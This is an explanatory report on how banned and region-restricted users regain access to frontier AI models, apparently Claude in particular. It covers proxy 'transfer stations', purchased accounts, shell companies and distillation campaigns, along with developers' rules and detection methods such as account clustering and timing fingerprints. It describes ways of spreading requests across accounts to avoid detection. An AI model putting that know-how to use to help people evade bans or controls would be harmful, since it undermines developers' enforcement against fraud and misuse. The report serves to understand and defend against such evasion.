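# How banned and geographically restricted users regain access to frontier AI models, and how well developers stop them

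## Who is shut out of frontier AI models, and how do they get back in?

Frontier AI models, the most capable ones available at a given time, mostly run on computers that their developers or a few large cloud companies control. Users reach the models over the internet and don't have their own copies, so the developer can cut off access at any time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, close the accounts of customers who break their rules and refuse to serve some countries, including China. Many of those shut out get access anyway, which is known as ban evasion. The term covers both people who return after a ban and people the developer never agreed to serve.

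Most of the public evidence concerns Anthropic, partly because it enforces its rules more strictly than its rivals. A 2026 WIRED article, *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, found that people in China can generally keep a ChatGPT account if they take some precautions. Claude users who take the same precautions often report losing their accounts without warning.

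### Accounts, tokens and bans

An account is a developer's record of a customer. It includes an email address, often a phone number and a payment card, and a history of use. There are two main ways to pay. A subscription gives one person the chat window and its companion tools for a flat monthly price, up to a usage limit. An API (application programming interface) lets the customer's own software send requests to the model automatically, and the developer bills for each token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. The software identifies its account with a key, a secret string that works like a password.

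Anthropic's consumer terms cover its Free, Pro and Max plans, while its commercial terms cover the API and the plans it sells to organisations. Of the company's nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, about $3.8 billion came from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

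Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbids customers to share a login or key, let anyone else use the account, or resell the service. Customers are responsible for everything that happens under their accounts. Enforcement depends on these rules because the developer treats each account as one customer and learns about a customer's conduct mostly through the account.

Anthropic's help page lists three grounds for a ban: repeated violations of its usage policy (the list of prohibited uses of Claude), opening an account from an unsupported location, and breaches of the terms of service. The company warns users whose prompts appear to break the policy. For API customers, the warnings depend on how much violating behaviour has built up across the whole account. Anthropic can also slow down or suspend an account, according to *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа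 к Claude* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. It can cut someone off without notice, and subscribers who lose access over a violation get no refund. Banned users are left with a login screen that has an appeal form, a button to delete the account and, with some restrictions, a way to export old data.

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, *System Trust and Reporting*, 2026), up from 1.45 million in the previous six months (*System Trust and Reporting*, January 2026 edition). Users filed 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans.

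The 11.4 million banned accounts do not represent 11.4 million people, since one operator can hold thousands. Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so outsiders cannot tell how many bans punished harmful conduct and how many removed fake registrations or users in unsupported countries. The nearly eightfold rise could come from better detection, more bulk registration, or both. Appeals amounted to only about 3.5% of bans, as one would expect if most of the accounts were disposable, but the rate would also be low if many real customers gave up without appealing.

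### Who the excluded are

Developers deny access to some people because of their conduct, to others because of their location, and to some companies because of their ownership. Developers have a different concern in each case.

Users banned for conduct include the people a safety team has most reason to fear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, run by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals, spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. One case involved a network of fake dating apps built to defraud its users, and another involved a surveillance system for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it cautions that they are not typical misuse. Many banned users will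 have done something much less serious or, as the 42,000 overturned bans suggest, nothing that deserved a ban. But someone who runs a fraud network uses the model for their work and treats a ban as a routine setback, so they have a strong reason to return, and the developer already has evidence of what they will do next.

Some people are shut out only because they live in an unsupported region. Anthropic's list of supported countries omits mainland China, Hong Kong and Russia. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (2026), Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, reports that the buyers of Claude access in China are professors, students, tech workers, individual developers and hobbyists. They mostly want help with programming. Academics and engineers in China told WIRED that they preferred Claude to domestic models for writing code. Qian also told WIRED that Chinese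 models were six to nine months behind American ones, with an obvious gap in coding.

In October 2026 a wave of bans hit ordinary users of this kind in Hong Kong, according to CNews' *Россиянам приготовиться. Claude массово блокирует пользователей за использование VPN* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. One user posted that Anthropic had written to say it was cancelling their account over "suspicious signals". Another, who still had access, rushed to back up everything and asked Claude to help.

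Each of these users poses about the same risk as a programmer in a country where the models are available, such as Canada. They matter more as a group because their money sustains a resale trade in which more dangerous customers can hide.

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the company's refusal of service to firms controlled by owners in those regions, wherever the firms operate. The policy in force since 12 November 2026 also covers the staff of any organisation with its headquarters in an unsupported country, according to 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026). An engineer in Berlin is therefore barred from using Claude at work if their employer has its headquarters in Shanghai. Anthropic argues that governments such as China's can compel these firms to hand over data or assist intelligence services,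 whatever the people inside them would prefer. Because this argument is about legal exposure, it applies to a games studio as much as to an AI laboratory.

A few of the laboratories, however, want to copy the model through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distill their own models, but Anthropic bars customers from distilling Claude to build a competitor. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through approximately 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, it had attributed more than 23 million exchanges from May to July to Moonshot alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*.

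Nobody has published a count of how many excluded users fall into each group. The claim that most of them want a coding tool is a well-informed impression, based on Qian's informal conversations and desk research and on WIRED's interviews. That claim is about the number of people, and a breakdown by number of requests could look different because a single laboratory can produce so much traffic.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing provides the nearest thing to a measure in money. An estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue between January and September 2026 came from customers it later restricted for breaking its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026). Anthropic did not identify those customers in the filing, but warned investors that some could return through replacement accounts.

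### Three ways back

The simplest way for an excluded person to regain access is to open a new account under different details or get one that someone else has opened. Cheng's December 2026 investigation, *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, found people in Indonesia, where Anthropic offers Claude, opening accounts and completing identity checks for customers in China. One student earned 20,000 rupiah, a little over a dollar, each time a person she had recruited finished a job. She did not know who would use the accounts. Such accounts need not involve any forgery, because a real person in a supported country passes the checks before handing the account to someone in an unsupported one.

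Users who go through an intermediary don't need their own account with the developer. The customer's software sends its request to a server abroad, which forwards it to the developer as its own and passes the answer back. Chinese users call such a service a "transfer station". Its operator usually keeps a pool of accounts and spreads many customers' requests across them. The developer sees only the operator's server and accounts, not the customers.

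The remaining way, which suits businesses, is to register a company in a permitted country or sign a contract there with a cloud provider. Some resellers have founded shell companies in the United States, the Middle East and Southeast Asia to sign business contracts with Anthropic or Amazon's cloud division, according to DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage*, which relays South Korean and American press reports. The contract can be genuine and the bills paid on time, with only the company's ownership hidden.

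| Way back | The person | The place | The past record | The owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New account | Hidden if the details belong to someone else | Hidden only if the user also disguises the connection | Hidden, because the history starts from zero | Rarely at issue for an individual |
| Unauthorised intermediary | Hidden among the other customers | Hidden behind the intermediary's server | Hidden | Hidden |
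| Company or cloud contract elsewhere | Often a named contact, who may be a front | Hidden behind the registered address | Hidden if the company is new | Hidden, which is the purpose |

People combine these methods. Anthropic describes resale networks that spread their traffic across both its API and cloud platforms, and it has accused MiniMax of running a resale service through an undisclosed shell company.

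Intermediaries can be legitimate. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, about $2.16 billion, and Reuters calculated that the platforms collected about 16 cents of every dollar. Smaller aggregators such as OpenRouter offer programmers a single connection to many developers' models. Qian points out that a transfer station looks functionally identical to an aggregator, but an authorised intermediary sells openly under an agreement with the developer, and its customers are bound by the developer's usage policy. An unauthorised reseller breaks its promise not to resell access, and has no reason to help the developer find out who sent a request.

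Although Anthropic permits Amazon and Google to host Claude, the technology they use to do so generally does not give Anthropic access to customers' prompts or the model's replies, according to its *Service Specific Terms*. Amazon and Google are therefore better placed than Anthropic to notice suspicious patterns on their own platforms. They are at least known companies that could investigate, and they have contracts to lose.

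### Why a refusal is not enough

Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests. They also control who can have an account, because a model's refusals depend on the request, and much of what developers object to does not show up there.

In an example Anthropic gives from the distillation campaigns, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to give insights grounded in real data with complete reasoning. Any business user might write this prompt, and a model that refused it would be useless. But when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, all aimed at one narrow skill, somebody is harvesting training data. Only someone who can look across requests and accounts will see the volume and repetition. Qian describes the possibility that attackers could also evade checks that look at requests or accounts one at a time, by splitting a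 harmful task into stages that each look innocent and sending them through different accounts.

Refusals are even less able to enforce regional rules, because these rules restrict who can use the model. A request from Shanghai to fix a sorting function contains nothing to refuse, so the developer has to act on the account.

A mistaken ban does more harm than a mistaken refusal, because the customer loses the tool and the work stored in it instead of just having to rephrase a question. A ban also achieves little unless the person stays out. Someone who returns under a new account leaves behind the warnings and violations on the old one, unless the developer connects the two. Someone with many accounts can also spread requests across them so that no single account stands out. Anthropic said that Moonshot relayed nearly 300,000 customer requests in one ten-day stretch, and The Free Press Journal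 puts the number of fraudulent accounts at 5,380. If Moonshot had spread the requests evenly over all of them, each account would have sent fewer than six a day.

Anthropic acknowledges that bans do not stop resale networks for long: "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place." One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Qian estimates that the suppliers behind such a service can set up a replacement within hours. For these networks, a ban means a short delay and paying for one more account. A hobbyist in Hong Kong who has just lost a year of saved conversations, however, may well decide not to try again.

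## What do the regional rules forbid, and why?

Programmers in Hong Kong can't use Claude because Anthropic allows access only from countries and regions on its list, and Hong Kong isn't on it. Besides Russia and China, the countries missing from the list include Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria, Cuba, Venezuela, Afghanistan, Myanmar and Yemen, according to 72news.ru. At first the rules restricted only where people could use Claude, and the rule about ownership came later.

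### From location to ownership

By March 2024, Anthropic's location rule already applied beyond its own website. Anthropic's (2024) terms for businesses using Claude through Google's cloud required both the customers and their users to be in supported countries. A Toronto firm that built a translation app on Claude therefore could not offer it to people in Shenzhen. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* now require business customers and their users to follow a separate Supported Regions Policy, and the consumer terms apply the same policy to individuals.

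OpenAI also restricts access by location. It warns in *Supported countries and territories* that it may block or suspend customers who use its services, or offer them to others, outside the listed countries. Its list differs somewhat from Anthropic's and includes Afghanistan, for instance, which Anthropic does not serve. Google likewise limits its Gemini API to a published list of regions.

Blocking traffic from a restricted region is harder than writing a rule against it. OpenAI had never supported mainland China, yet developers there were still reaching its API in June 2024, when the company announced that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries from 9 July. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, said at the time that its service for eligible business customers in China had not changed. So for a while, a Chinese company that OpenAI refused could still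 use the same model through Azure.

A rule based on location also does not stop a Chinese company's subsidiaries abroad from using the models. The Financial Times pointed to a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that served to get around controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

In September 2025 Anthropic formally closed this gap by banning companies controlled from unsupported regions. The ban covers any entity "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions". In TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns*, Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years at international firms in China, called it the first formal, public prohibition of this kind by a major US AI company. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese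 firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) describes how some of the targeted companies, reportedly including Ant Group and ByteDance, got around the ban.

### What changed in November 2026

Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) points out that Anthropic's ban on employees of Russian companies dates from 2025, although Russian media presented it as new when the revised Supported Regions Policy took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic had described the revised text as a clarification in a note on 8 October, according to The Geek's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026).

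That is mostly right, since the 2025 rule already applied wherever a company operated. But the new policy's wording is broader. The 50% clause in the 2025 announcement referred to owners that were companies headquartered in an unsupported region. The new policy also covers individual owners, and it bars organisations registered in an unsupported region as well as those headquartered there. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* lists the tests as where an entity is incorporated, where it is headquartered, and who owns a majority of it or controls it.

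Because the rule covers individual owners, it may also bar companies owned by emigrants. Suppose a Russian programmer moves to Spain and founds a company there. 72news.ru describes the excluded owners as "citizens" and legal entities of unsupported states, which would bar the company. The Geek describes them as people or organisations "from" unsupported regions, which could mean only those still based there. The second reading better fits the policy's treatment of individual users, since Anthropic does not refuse someone merely for holding a Russian passport.

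For individuals, the rules depend on where they are and whom they work for:

- A Russian citizen who lives in Spain and works for an independent Spanish company may use Claude.
- The same person may not use it for a job with a Moscow company, even from Spain.
- A Canadian may not use it while in Shanghai, since Anthropic also refuses people who are physically in an unsupported place.

The policy applies to the chat website, the programming tool Claude Code, the office assistant Cowork, the API, and Claude sold through cloud platforms and authorised resellers. In 2025 Tom's Hardware noted, in *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, that Anthropic had not yet explained how it would enforce the ownership rule through global cloud resellers. The new text clearly covers cloud customers, but someone still has to look up who owns them.

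The rules on resale are in a different document, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. It now forbids users to resell Claude or pass on access through unauthorised means, including through services that send other people's requests through consumer subscriptions or disguise which product is making the request. Users also may not give anyone access in breach of the Supported Regions Policy, return after a ban through another account, let a banned person use their account, or pay with stolen or fraudulent details. The Russian report *Anthropic запретила перепродажу и проксирование доступа к Claude* says the clauses on resale and payment were the ones added in November.

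The consumer terms already prohibited resale, but they bind only the account holder. Anthropic applies the Usage Policy to everyone who submits a request, including customers of cloud platforms and users of other companies' apps. A student in Shenzhen who buys access from a transfer station has never signed anything with Anthropic, but under this policy both the student and the seller are breaking the rules. Anthropic can do little to punish the student, who has no account to close. The clause is more useful against the seller and any authorised customer who supplies the seller.

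### A chain of 60% stakes

The ownership rule is easy to apply when a Chinese company owns 80% of a foreign one, but harder when there is another company between them. For example, if a Shanghai company owns 60% of a Singapore firm, and that firm owns 60% of a Dubai firm, it is less clear whether the Dubai firm may use Claude.

One way to measure indirect ownership is to multiply the stakes:

0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36

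By this measure, the Shanghai company owns 36% of the Dubai firm, well under half. If the Dubai firm paid out all its profits as dividends, and the Singapore firm did the same, the Shanghai company would receive 36% of the Dubai firm's profits.

The Shanghai company controls the Dubai firm even though it is entitled to only about a third of its profits. With 60% of the Singapore firm's shares, the Shanghai company can normally choose that firm's directors, who decide how to vote the Singapore firm's own 60% of the Dubai firm. That 60% is enough to choose the Dubai directors as well.

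Anthropic's wording supports the reading based on control. The 2025 announcement bars organisations whose ownership structures "subject them to control" from an unsupported jurisdiction, and it introduces the 50% threshold with the words "this includes", so a firm below the threshold can still be barred. The November policy also treats control as a ground separate from majority ownership. The Dubai firm should therefore be refused, unless some special arrangement, such as a shareholder agreement that gives outside investors a veto over the board, means that the Shanghai company does not really control it. The announcement gives no formula for indirect stakes, so a company in this position has some room to argue that 36% is the relevant number.

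The US Treasury settled the same problem for sanctions years ago. Its Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned people or companies together own 50% or more of it, directly or indirectly. OFAC applies this test at each level of ownership instead of multiplying the percentages. If a sanctioned owner has 60% of the Singapore firm, that firm counts as sanctioned, and so does any company in which it holds at least half. In an example OFAC published, a sanctioned person owns 50% of one company, which owns 50% of another. OFAC treats both companies as sanctioned, even though multiplying would put the person's stake in the second at only 25%.

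OFAC's rule depends only on ownership, however, so a company run by sanctioned people is not automatically sanctioned. Anthropic's rule is stricter about control but slightly looser about ownership, with a threshold of more than 50% rather than OFAC's at least 50%. The table compares the two rules for a company whose owner is in an unsupported region (Anthropic) or sanctioned (OFAC).

| Who owns the firm | Share by multiplication | Anthropic's rule | OFAC's rule |
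|---|---|---|---|
| The owner has 60% of a company that has 60% of the firm | 36% | No access, if the stakes bring control | Under sanctions |
| The owner has exactly 50% | 50% | Depends on who has control | Under sanctions |
| Two such owners have 30% each | 60% | No access, on the natural reading | Under sanctions |
| The owner has 40% and the right to appoint most directors | 40% | No access, because of control | Not automatically under sanctions |

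A firm that hides its owners from Anthropic breaks a contract and mainly risks losing its account, whereas an American company that does business with a sanctioned firm breaks the law and risks heavy fines. Because of that legal risk, banks and large companies pay for databases that trace ownership.

### What Washington and Beijing require

Anthropic chose these restrictions itself, but in June 2026 the US government imposed one. According to BitsMinds, a small technology news site, an export-control directive forced the company to take two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline worldwide. Export controls are laws that restrict which technology can go abroad and who can receive it.

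US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A developer that doesn't know its users' citizenship therefore could not be sure of complying while it offered the model to anyone at all. That would explain why Anthropic shut the models off for everybody, including customers in the US.

On 16 June, readers noticed that Anthropic's revised privacy policy had a new section on "Verification Data", due to take effect on 8 July. BitsMinds took it to mean that US citizens could regain access by showing a government identity document, but that business customers would not have that option. King of Computer Media's *Anthropic quietly added identity verification terms to its privacy policy* (2026) said only that the change was "seemingly" preparing for access by US citizens only. That caution makes sense because a privacy policy describes what data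 a company may collect and does not promise anyone a service.

The shutdown was temporary, and citizenship did not become a general condition for using Claude. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that in November some users kept their access after identity checks with Chinese passports, although at least one lost it after the passport had been accepted. As the shutdown shows, a government order can be much more drastic than a developer's own rule. Anthropic can tolerate some mistakes under its regional policy because it can let people in and remove them later, but under an export ban each mistake could break the law.

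China has its own restrictions on services like Claude. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, apply to any company that offers such a service to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that incites people to subvert the state. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The regulator can have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

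To open Claude to the Chinese public, Anthropic would have to add China to its list of supported countries and also agree to political controls on the model's answers. The Chinese rules exempt companies that use generative AI internally without offering it to the public, so they would not stop a games studio in Chengdu from writing its code with Claude. Anthropic's own policy is the main legal obstacle for such a studio.

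### Why refuse a whole country?

Anthropic gave several reasons for the ownership rule in 2025, starting with the risk of compelled data sharing. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work. The government could make a Chinese customer hand over Claude's answers and anything the customer had built with them, but not the model itself, because customers never have a copy.

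Another reason for the rules is Anthropic's fear that subsidiaries of Chinese companies could use Claude to develop applications that end up serving hostile armed forces and intelligence agencies. The Usage Policy already forbids everyone to design weapons with Claude, but a ban on whole companies also covers ordinary software that an army could use. For example, software that schedules repairs for a fleet of delivery vans can do the same for army trucks, and Anthropic could learn little from the request about which it was for.

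The argument from distillation is similar. Anthropic can enforce its ban on distillation only after noticing it, and by then the other laboratory has the data. Refusing the laboratory as a customer would prevent the loss, if the refusal works. In June 2026, after announcing the ownership rule, Anthropic accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of a massive distillation campaign, according to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026). Alibaba is one of the companies the rule was supposed to keep out, so the accusation supports Anthropic's reason for the rule but casts doubt on how well the rule works.

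Anthropic also objected that these companies could use its models to compete globally with "trusted technology companies" from the United States and its allies. This reason is partly commercial, and it counts as a security reason only if one accepts, as Anthropic does, that American leadership in AI makes the world safer. Anthropic presents its regional restrictions as part of a wider policy that includes strong export controls.

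Kommersant's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave a more ordinary reason for the November tightening, saying it was preparing for a stock market listing and first wanted to remove customers who were breaking the regional policy.

### The costs

An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times in 2025 that the ownership rule would reduce revenue by "low hundreds of millions of dollars". A loss of $200 million would be a little over 4% of the company's revenue that year. Cook expected the immediate commercial effect to be modest, because American AI companies already faced barriers in China and the larger Chinese groups were choosing local technology anyway. Anthropic is growing fast enough to bear the loss, and its willingness to accept it is some evidence that the security concerns are sincere.

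The lost customers' next move is harder to predict. If they go to another American developer, Anthropic has given up the revenue and the United States has gained very little security. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company, for example, could switch to a developer that restricts access only by location. Cook predicted that Anthropic's decision would raise the question of whether other companies should follow. Much of the ownership rule's value depends on whether they do, at least for preventing military use, since a rival's model might serve just as well. Even if no other company follows, the rule could still help protect Claude from distillation.

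If blocked customers switch to Chinese AI companies, the restrictions may strengthen the companies they were meant to hold back. Chinese companies have tried to win these customers. After OpenAI's block in 2024, Alibaba offered free tokens to developers who moved to its Qwen-plus model. Within hours of Anthropic's announcement in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, the Chinese start-up Zhipu released tools for switching from Claude to its own GLM-4.5 and offered 20 million free tokens, or roughly 15 million words. These offers are not evidence of how many customers switched.

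On Kodik, a platform run by the Russian company ArchiTech AI, the share of requests that went to Chinese models rose from 15.4% in May 2026 to 38% in November, according to Sostav's *90% россиян могли потерять доступ к Claude*. Most of that rise must have come before the revised policy took effect on 12 November. Earlier enforcement may have contributed, since Anthropic had begun identity checks in April, but so may better or cheaper Chinese models. Kodik's customers also may not be typical of Russia as a whole.

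CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) reports that more than half of the business contacts of MWS AI, a Russian AI company, plan to use open Chinese models more in the next three months. Alexander Danilov, who runs the Russian automation platform Nodul, told the news agency TASS that companies don't want to build their processes on technology that a geopolitical decision could take away at any moment. He added that Russian companies were already moving to Chinese models and that Anthropic's policy would only speed this up.

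Supporters of the restrictions could use that last remark to argue that if customers in these countries were leaving anyway, continuing to serve them would only have delayed the change and given Chinese laboratories more time to learn from Claude. Whether this argument succeeds depends on what holds those laboratories back. If they are short of computing power and good training data, export controls on chips and a ban on distillation slow them down, and a few more customers won't make up the difference. If they mainly lack revenue and feedback from demanding programmers, Anthropic's restrictions help them by sending them customers who provide both. The Russian figures can't settle this because they show where customers went, not how quickly the models improved.

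The rules also exclude people who pose no risk. Anthropic's list includes Ukraine but leaves out Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions. Russia occupies only part of some of these regions, and Ukraine holds the cities of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. Izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні* (2026) reports that people there have lost access anyway. None of Anthropic's stated reasons applies to a Ukrainian firm in a city that Ukraine governs, yet under the rule about organisations, a firm registered in Kherson remains barred even if its staff have moved to Kyiv or left the country.

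Zoom and the games company Electronic Arts had cut off the same two cities before Anthropic did, as Western companies often apply sanctions along regional boundaries instead of the front line. These boundaries don't shift with the fighting, and a company that follows them is less likely to serve occupied territory by accident. That is a reasonable argument for using simple boundaries, but not for refusing all exceptions. Anthropic already accepts applications from users who want fewer safeguards for legitimate work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. It could review a Ukrainian company's registration papers in the same way, and there would be few applicants from two cities.

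## How does a developer recognise a banned user who has returned?

To connect a new account with a banned one, a developer has to rely on indirect evidence, such as sign-up and payment details, network location, the technical data attached to each request, and the user's behaviour over time.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists what a developer can examine to detect misuse: the prompt, the model's first response, the rest of the conversation, the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. Developers may leave some of these out to save money, protect privacy or avoid inconveniencing customers with identity checks. A returning user's prompts may be ordinary, so recognising that user depends mostly on the last three, which are also the most intrusive.

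### What each kind of evidence shows

When a new account has the same phone number as a banned one, the same person probably controls both. But phone companies reissue old numbers, and relatives sometimes share a number. Matching email domains are much weaker evidence, since they may only mean that two people work for the same company.

Every request also arrives from an IP address, a number that identifies an internet connection and indicates its approximate location. The developer can check whether the address is in a supported country and whether a banned account has used it. However, everyone in an office or a university may share one address. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Niverthi, Verma and Kumar, 2022) gives this as a reason why searching for banned users by IP address leads to mistakes. A change of address is just as ambiguous. If an account's address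 changes from Toronto to Singapore overnight, the owner may have sold the account or travelled.

Payment details are stronger evidence, because a bank has usually checked who holds the card. Anthropic found shared payment methods among the accounts it attributed to DeepSeek. But a small company may pay for all its employees' accounts with one card, and a parent may pay for a student's. If the developer treated a shared card as proof that the accounts belonged to the same person, banning one employee would lead it to ban all their colleagues too.

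Request metadata is the information that travels with a request apart from its text, such as the time and the software that sent it. Anthropic says it used metadata to trace some of the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata from another campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. Most metadata is less distinctive. Thousands of programmers who use the same tool with its default settings will send requests with nearly identical metadata.

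Behaviour over time includes what someone uses the model for, what hours they use it, and how they write. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey of detection methods, describes StyloCPA, a system that looks for sudden changes in the style of a user's posts. Such a change may mean that the account has been sold or automated. A new job could also change a user's style, especially on an AI service, where someone who used to ask for recipes may start pasting in error messages.

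Writing style is of limited use for identifying an individual. *PromptPrint* (2026) tested whether software could recognise people by their prompts. Using style alone, the software ranked the right person first only 24.9% of the time. Style varies between people, but it also varies with the task. For example, the same user's coding requests had shorter sentences, more commands and more digits than their factual questions. Style can still slightly strengthen a match based on other evidence.

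### From shared details to clusters

Each of these signals has innocent explanations, so developers look for accounts that have several things in common. The usual method treats the accounts as a network.

Each account becomes a point, and the software draws a link between two points if the accounts share an attribute. The link gets a weight that depends on how rare the attribute is. One simple way to set it is

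weight = log₁₀(all accounts ÷ accounts with the attribute)

so that each extra point of weight means the attribute is ten times rarer. The numbers below are invented, for a service with 10 million accounts.

| Shared attribute | Accounts that have it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The same payment card | 4 | 6.4 |
| The same office network | 500 | 4.3 |
| The same programming tool | 2,000,000 | 0.7 |

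The software adds up the weights for each pair of accounts and drops links whose total is too low. If the minimum is 6, two accounts with the same card stay connected, but two that share only the office network and the tool, for a total of 5.0, do not.

Next it looks for dense clusters, groups in which most accounts are linked to most of the others. Five accounts form ten possible pairs. If nine of those pairs have strong links, one operator may well be running all five accounts. If only four links join the accounts in a chain, the ones at either end may belong to strangers. Some newer methods in the survey also compare what the accounts write, so a cluster has to match in content as well as links.

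Finally, a reviewer or another program checks whether the cluster contains a banned account and whether its accounts were opened together or do the same work.

The method adds weights as if the attributes were independent, but they often aren't. Colleagues share a network, a tool and perhaps a company card just because they work together. In the example, their links would score 11.4, the highest possible total, although they have done nothing wrong. So a cluster is good evidence that the accounts have something in common, but the reviewer still has to find out what.

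### What Wikipedia's banned users had in common

Niverthi and colleagues carried out the first data-driven study of ban evasion, using Wikipedia's records of people who ran several accounts. They found 8,551 cases in which a banned user opened a new account and was banned again. Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days of the earlier ban.

The returning users tended to go back to the same subjects. On a scale from 0 (no pages in common) to 1 (exactly the same pages), the overlap between the pages edited by the old and new accounts averaged 0.12, compared with 0.0001 for unrelated pairs of accounts. The old and new accounts also had more similar vocabulary than the unrelated pairs.

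The researchers trained a simple statistical model on these similarities and measured its accuracy by AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen returning user a higher score than a randomly chosen user who is not returning. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The model distinguished returning users from harmless newcomers with an AUC of 0.85 after an account's first three edits, and from other troublemakers with an AUC of 0.90 once an account had drawn a complaint. When a new account was known to belong to a returning user, the model nearly always ranked that user's old account first among the candidates.

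These results probably would not carry over to an AI service. Wikipedia editors work on named public pages, and someone banned while fighting over an article often returns to it. A fraudster who resumes the same scam with Claude might be similarly recognisable, but a programmer who asks for help with a sorting function is hard to tell apart from the many others who do the same. The method also needs an earlier account to compare with the new one, and many people in unsupported regions have never had one.

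The study could also include only evaders whom Wikipedia had caught, a limitation that applies to nearly all research on this subject. Niverthi and colleagues cite a figure from Reddit that moderators there identify just 10% of evaders, and the other 90% may be harder to recognise. Even among the evaders Wikipedia caught, 31.8% kept their new account longer than their old one.

### Linking AI accounts by their timing

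A more recent paper, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026), looked at AI services directly. It examined only when each request arrived and when its answer finished, not what users wrote.

Suppose an operator runs eight programs that share 40 accounts. Each program waits for the answer to one request before sending the next, often through a different account. No more than eight accounts are busy at any moment, and when one stops another soon starts, a pattern that 40 unrelated customers would not produce.

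Khilar measures turn-taking with the ratio

R = Var(N) ÷ ΣVar(Xᵢ)

where Xᵢ is the number of requests that account i has in progress and N is the total for the group. If the accounts are independent, their variances add up and R is 1. If they take turns, one account's rise cancels another's fall, so the total stays steady and R is lower. For eight programs that are each busy 80% of the time and choose among the 40 accounts at random, R is (1 − 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8/40), or about 0.2.

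After another alarm has flagged some of an operator's accounts, a developer could use timing to help find the rest. In Khilar's earlier work, a test based on the content of prompts identified only 12% to 31% of the accounts in a campaign, although at least 94% of those it identified did belong to it. To test timing, Khilar planted simulated groups of accounts among 1,611 to 3,069 real accounts on Chutes, a public platform that runs AI models. Starting from a fifth of a group's accounts, the method ranked the remaining ones above the real accounts with an AUC of 0.94 to 1.00 within 20 minutes.

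That range covers the four types of group on which the method worked best. In a separate test on 742 accounts, the AUC for other types was between 0.64 and 0.81, and in an earlier run the method did no better than chance on one type. The method can also make a fair number of mistakes even when its AUC is high. In one run with 703 accounts, Khilar selected as many top-ranked accounts as there were in the hidden group, and only 72% of those selected belonged to it.

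The method worked much less well when it had no known accounts to start from. It failed to find a planted group in any of the three one-hour samples of Chutes traffic. It did find 46 real accounts that had each completed between 183 and 191 requests in an hour, which is far too even to be chance. Software was evidently distributing requests to them in turn, but nobody has established whether this was improper.

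One group in Khilar's tests represented an honest company that spreads its work over ten accounts, and the method linked those accounts perfectly. Khilar writes that timing shows that accounts share machinery, but not why they share it.

On the Chutes data, Khilar's software also wrongly flagged up to 4% of random groups of busy accounts. That rate may not hold elsewhere, because an alarm threshold that produced acceptably few false alarms in one hour of heavy traffic produced too many in another. Khilar therefore recommends that each service set its threshold from its own past traffic. The campaigns were simulated, so detection rates for real ones could be lower. The method finds software that shares accounts, so it would do little to catch a banned person who opens one new account and types into the chat window.

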